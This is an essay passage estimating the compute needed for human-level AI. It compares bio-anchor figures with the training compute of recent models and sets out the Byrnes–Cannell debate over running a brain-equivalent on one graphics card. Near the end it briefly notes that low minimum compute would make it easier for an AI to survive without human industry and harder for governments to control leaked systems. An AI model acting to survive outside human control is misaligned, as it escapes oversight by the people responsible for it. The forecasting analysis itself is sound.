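GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Most leading developers no longer publish such figures, but we can estimate some of them. A common rule is to count six operations per active parameter for each training token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. It also finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest runs would reach about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

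| Anchor or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | calculated from published details |
| Lifetime anchor, unadjusted | 10^24 | Carlsmith's brain estimate × 30 years |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 10^25 | calculated from published details |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | outside estimate |
| Largest models of 2026 | 7 × 10^26 | extrapolation |
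| Lifetime anchor, adjusted | 10^28 | Cotra's median |
| Neural network anchor, short horizon | 10^31 | Cotra's median |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | Cotra's median |
| Neural network anchor, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Cotra's median |
| Neural network anchor, long horizon | 10^38 | Cotra's median |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | Cotra's median |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45 for the evolution anchor, but even the lower figure is far beyond any real training run.

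Cotra's medians assume 2020 training methods, so a fair comparison must account for better algorithms since then. If these have made each operation three times as useful every year, as Epoch AI estimates, 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is 50 times the adjusted lifetime anchor and a twentieth of the short-horizon anchor. This conversion is very rough because the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the model.

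Models with this much training can do many kinds of skilled work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that longer measurements are unreliable with its current tasks. Astral Codex Ten still describes human-level general AI as not yet invented. If that is right, passing the lifetime anchor has not been enough to produce it with present methods.

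The essay also infers from METR's results that the short-horizon anchor is wrong, because AI can already do tasks lasting much longer than seconds. That seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of each training example. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which has a very short horizon, yet they can do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this favours the short-horizon anchor over the longer ones.

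Cotra's dates were late mainly because she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is the difference between a 600-fold increase and a 140,000-fold one, and most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. The anchors mattered less. The essay finds that keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed her forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

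With 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in an anchor changes the date by about a year, compared with nearly two years at the growth rate Cotra expected.

Cotra wrote that the lifetime anchor would be most plausible if a model could be transformative while using only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of human-like thought, with training examples lasting one to ten seconds. She doubted this because such a model would have to be much more efficient than the brain. But at the speed of human conversation, DeepSeek's V4-Pro runs at about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a two-thousandth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Like the earlier comparison of operations per word, this comparison ignores the brain's other work and the model's long reasoning, and it isn't clear that V4-Pro is transformative in Cotra's sense. Still, a system with a wide range of human skills can evidently run on far less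 compute than she expected.

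## How far should a surplus lower those estimates?

If people could manage with one synapse in every ten thousand, some explanations of the surplus would imply that a machine needs only a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power. Other explanations would not, and on one of them, a machine with less memory would need more compute than the brain.

### Four kinds of surplus

We can start with two estimates. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considers 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses can store 50 terabytes. If that is ten thousand times more storage than the brain needs, removing the surplus leaves 5 gigabytes.

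Suppose first that the surplus is only unused storage. Every synapse still passes on spikes, and its strength still affects the result, but the strengths together contain just 5 gigabytes of information. A machine could compress them but would still have to do the calculation for each synapse, so it would need 5 gigabytes of storage and 10^15 FLOP/s. Similarly, a tiny genome network could generate the 636,000 weights of Shuvaev and colleagues' digit-reading network, but reading a digit still took a multiplication for each one.

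Synapses would have unused storage if people didn't live long enough to fill them, or if the brain's learning rules stored information poorly. Copied circuits in the sensory areas also create surplus storage, because they contain the same weights, but each copy processes a different patch of the scene. AlexNet's convolutional layers store each weight only once, yet they still do a separate multiplication for every place in the picture where they use it. So copying doesn't lower the compute estimate, even if it explains the surplus in sensory areas.

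Copies that all process the same input are different. If 36 noisy synapses hold the same strength and receive the same spike so that their errors average out, a chip can replace them with one stored number and one multiplication. Memory and compute then both fall 36-fold. If the whole surplus were like this, a machine would need 5 gigabytes and 10^11 FLOP/s. Engineers could also leave out any brain tissue that grew as a by-product and does nothing, which would reduce both further. But there is little evidence that either duplication or useless tissue explains more than a factor of a few tens. Single neurons seem too reliable to need thousands of copies, and humans have only two and a half times as many neurons as other great apes.

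If the brain needs its extra synapses for learning, training takes as much compute as before, but the finished system can shrink. Pruning and distillation suggest a reduction of about tenfold, which would bring running compute down to 10^14 FLOP/s. But a system that keeps learning while it runs can't simply discard its spare capacity. Byrnes thinks such learning is essential, but he guesses that keeping track of unlikely hypotheses involves less than 1 per cent of the spikes that cross synapses. The rest of the time, a machine could use a much smaller store of its current beliefs.

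Finally, the brain may use extra memory to avoid computation. Someone who knows the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has stored 144 answers and doesn't have to work them out. Cannell's example is a neural network that represents a three-dimensional scene. The network is very compact, but it uses all its parameters to find the colour of a single point. A search tree takes up far more memory, but it can find one entry among a million in about 20 steps. If the brain resembles the tree, compressing its contents would increase the compute a machine needs.

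An energy-saving code can have this effect too. In the earlier example, 4,800 neurons with about 160 active at a time did the same work as 1,000 neurons with 500 active. If each neuron had the same number of synapses, the smaller network would have about a fifth as many synapses but would send about three times as many spikes through them.

The table shows the result if only one of these causes explained the entire ten-thousandfold surplus. Training compute is the FLOP/s needed while learning multiplied by the lifetime anchor's 10^9 seconds.

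| Cause of the surplus | Memory | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surplus | 50 TB | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Unused storage | 5 GB | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Repeated computation | 5 GB | 10^11 | 10^20 |
| Needed only for learning | 50 TB in training, 5 GB afterwards | 10^11 | 10^24 |
| Memory used to save computation | 5 GB | more than 10^15 | more than 10^24 |

Even 50 terabytes of memory is feasible. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 need systems with several terabytes of fast memory, and puts Nvidia's largest linked systems at 14 or 20 terabytes. Three or four of the Nvidia systems could hold all 50 terabytes. Lowering the memory estimate therefore matters most to someone who wants to run human-level AI on a single home computer.

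### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a gaming PC could probably run human-level AI. He considers an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

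Byrnes starts his compute estimate from Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, but lowers the top of the range to 10^14. He thinks the highest synapse count comes from an unexplained number in a talk, and that 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike, but Byrnes thinks one is enough, partly because of a model in which dendrites do little more than simple logic. In a simplified version of that model, a cluster of ten neighbouring synapses responds only if all ten are active at once, and the neuron receives a signal if any of its clusters responds. At one operation per spike, Byrnes's estimate is at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

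Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the chip of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which means keeping track of thousands of transistors and wires. He thinks simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator. Programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly for a chip, and he guesses, without justifying the number, that this would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 100. He also expects small savings from leaving out functions such as smell, and perhaps larger ones because evolution had almost no time to adapt the brain to science. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 an RTX 4090 can do, as a very conservative upper bound.

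This half of the argument depends on how much of the brain's activity a chip could replace with something simpler, not on the storage surplus. That amount probably varies between circuits. The circuits Byrnes uses as examples, such as the crustacean neurons in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, only produce a rhythm, which takes one line of code. But nobody has found a similar shortcut for recognising faces. The best programs for that are themselves networks that compute millions of weighted sums, so much of the hundredfold saving might not be available for face recognition.

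In 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, whereas imperfect imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. This illustrates well how much extra computing power unnecessary detail can require. But even the imperfect imitations needed a processor with about eight times the console's clock speed.

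The surplus matters for the memory half of the argument. Byrnes originally estimated that a brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of information. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read that much 100 times a second. He doubts that this speed is necessary, because most memories seem to stay inactive until something prompts them. Someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a silly drawing a friend once made, but see the likeness immediately when the friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched its whole memory several times a second, people wouldn't need such reminders.

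Byrnes later raised his storage estimate to 100 gigabytes and said that this hardly affected his conclusion, because he had left plenty of room for error. The change seems to matter more than that, because the card has 24 gigabytes of memory and most of the information would have to stay in a slower part of the computer. That might be fine if the machine could quickly find the small part it needed for each thought, but nobody knows how to build such a system.

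### Cannell's objections

Cannell agrees that the brain has about 10^14 synaptic events per second, but thinks a graphics card would have to do far more arithmetic to reproduce them. A card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, in which every unit in one group connects to every unit in another, but the brain's connections are sparse. In his comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that a dense version would need ten times as many connections, most of them set to zero, and would have to update them all 100 times a second, which comes to 10^17 FLOP/s. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a lower figure of about 10^16 FLOP/s.

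Cannell also thinks the speed of memory would limit the card before arithmetic did. A card running one copy of a network has to fetch each weight from memory and uses it only once before fetching the next. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second would require 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can deliver. He accepts that the brain probably holds much less information than its synapses could store. But he argues that circuits which save computation and energy are never also compact, so an efficient machine would still need close to the brain's full number of connections.

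This objection is strongest for the machine Byrnes imagines, a single card running a single mind. A company with thousands of users could greatly reduce the memory-speed problem by batching, but it would still have to multiply by the zeros.

Byrnes answers that if the brain used extra memory to save computation, it should need fewer operations per thought than a compact model such as GPT-3. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. If a tenth of the cortex does comparable work, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 10^13 FLOP per second × 0.3 seconds, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP. By this reckoning, the brain uses ten times as much computation per thought as GPT-3 uses per token.

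The comparison is too rough to settle the question. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, which reduces its advantage to threefold. Cannell's reply uses 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain instead of 10^14, which gives the brain a threefold advantage. It is also far from clear that processing one token is equivalent to having one thought.

Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether a machine has to copy the brain's layout. Byrnes points out that the cortex contains columns of about 100 closely connected neurons. A programmer who knew what a column did might be able to write a single function to do the same job instead of simulating 100 neurons. Cannell thinks networks like today's are probably about as good as any design gets, because evolution arrived at similar solutions in several separate lineages and AI researchers have since rediscovered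 them. His reasoning makes a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a long series of small improvements.

Another commenter, a computer engineer, put the requirement at about 960 A100 cards, or perhaps $50 million of equipment. That estimate allows one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, so it assumes no surplus. If a person's knowledge could be compressed to 10 gigabytes, most of those cards would be unnecessary, though the machine would still have to do the arithmetic.

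Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain a huge amount of computation, make up for it with brute force, and still not have found the principle a few years later. He also mentions problems nobody has thought of, and the possibility that his memory argument is confused and a machine really needs 10 to 100 terabytes. He is less worried that researchers will get stuck with a needlessly complicated algorithm, because he expects someone to simplify it within three years.

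### From a 1982 processor to 10^17 FLOP/s

Yudkowsky has made the much more extreme claim, which Byrnes quotes, that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got one to run on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether coming close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

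Byrnes found no written justification for this. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that people need more knowledge than that. Thomas Landauer's estimate of what people remember, the lowest considered here, is 125 megabytes, almost eight times that limit. Another critic pointed out that even a few operations on every pixel of a live video would be too much for the processor. Cannell similarly argues that even the cleverest engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600.

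Chess is a better example of how little hardware an intellectual task may need. Paul Christiano observed in 2018 that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play far better than any human. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. But Cannell notes that a very small network can capture everything about how a board game works, so enlarging the network soon stops helping. Science requires knowledge of a much more complicated world, and Christiano said that doing science makes better use of a human brain than playing chess does.

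At the other extreme, Byrnes cites a median forecast of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from 108 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A newer version of the question, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019), has a median of 1.6 × 10^17 from 126 forecasters, still about 1,600 times Byrnes's upper bound. The middle half of the forecast runs from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19, a range of more than five orders of magnitude. The RTX 4090 falls below the low end of that range.

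They may be forecasting something different. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asks about a system that thinks at roughly human speed and either emulates a brain, passes a strong Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person) or otherwise matches human intelligence. Byrnes thinks a huge language model might meet such a standard by brute force without being able to do science like von Neumann. The forecast would then be high because the software was inefficient, even though the task was easier than doing such science.

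### First systems and refined systems

Yudkowsky assumes software written by a superintelligence when he estimates that a 286 would be enough, and Byrnes assumes several years of improvement after a breakthrough when he estimates that a gaming PC would be. The first company to build human-level AI will have neither, so its system could need far more compute than a refined one. If the training compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will halve 15 times in ten years, falling about 33,000-fold. The first system could therefore use more than ten thousand times as much compute as its successors, even if the human brain had no surplus.

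To predict when human-level AI will arrive, we only need to estimate how much compute the first system will require, because a company that can afford a data centre won't wait until the same program runs on a gaming PC. The minimum compute needed matters for other questions, such as whether governments could control who runs these systems once the software has leaked. Byrnes notes that Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090 cards, apparently mostly to individuals. The minimum also affects how easily an AI could survive without human industry, since replacing one chip is much easier than replacing a data centre.

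Byrnes doubts that the first human-level system will necessarily run on one of the world's largest computers. People try out many more ideas on small machines, so a start-up or a university group might find a much better algorithm and reach human level on the hardware it had. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes an older scenario of this kind, in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little compute. In that case, the first system might already use close to the minimum compute needed. So far, though, the most capable language models have come from companies with very large computers, so the data centre is a better basis for forecasts until someone finds such an algorithm.

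Training is a separate obstacle. Byrnes estimates that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. He contrasts this with Holden Karnofsky's claim that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. The only good explanation Byrnes has for the difference is that the algorithms differ. If a machine could run on 10^14 FLOP/s and learn as a person does, 20 years of experience would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3. Cannell expects training to take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP on graphics cards.

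### How much difference would a discount make?

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude, as much as the surplus does. The best-supported discounts are much smaller. A tenfold reduction after learning would lower 10^15 to 10^14, and replacing 36 noisy synapses with one would lower it to about 3 × 10^13, both still within his range. A full ten-thousandfold discount would give 10^11, which is below his range, but it would require nearly all of the brain's synapses to duplicate one another's work or to be useless after learning.

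The choice of hardware matters at least as much. Byrnes and Cannell both accept about 10^14 synaptic events per second, but Byrnes treats 10^14 FLOP/s as more than enough, while Cannell's comments imply 10^17. Their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, before any reduction for surplus, because they disagree about how to run a brain-like network on a graphics card.

Even large discounts have modest effects on forecast dates. At recent growth rates, a tenfold discount on a training requirement would bring the date forward by about a year, and a ten-thousandfold discount by about four. This applies only to requirements that developers haven't yet met. They have already trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the unadjusted lifetime anchor, so lowering that anchor to 10^20 can't bring the date forward. It would only make a shortage of compute a less plausible explanation for what today's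 systems still can't do.
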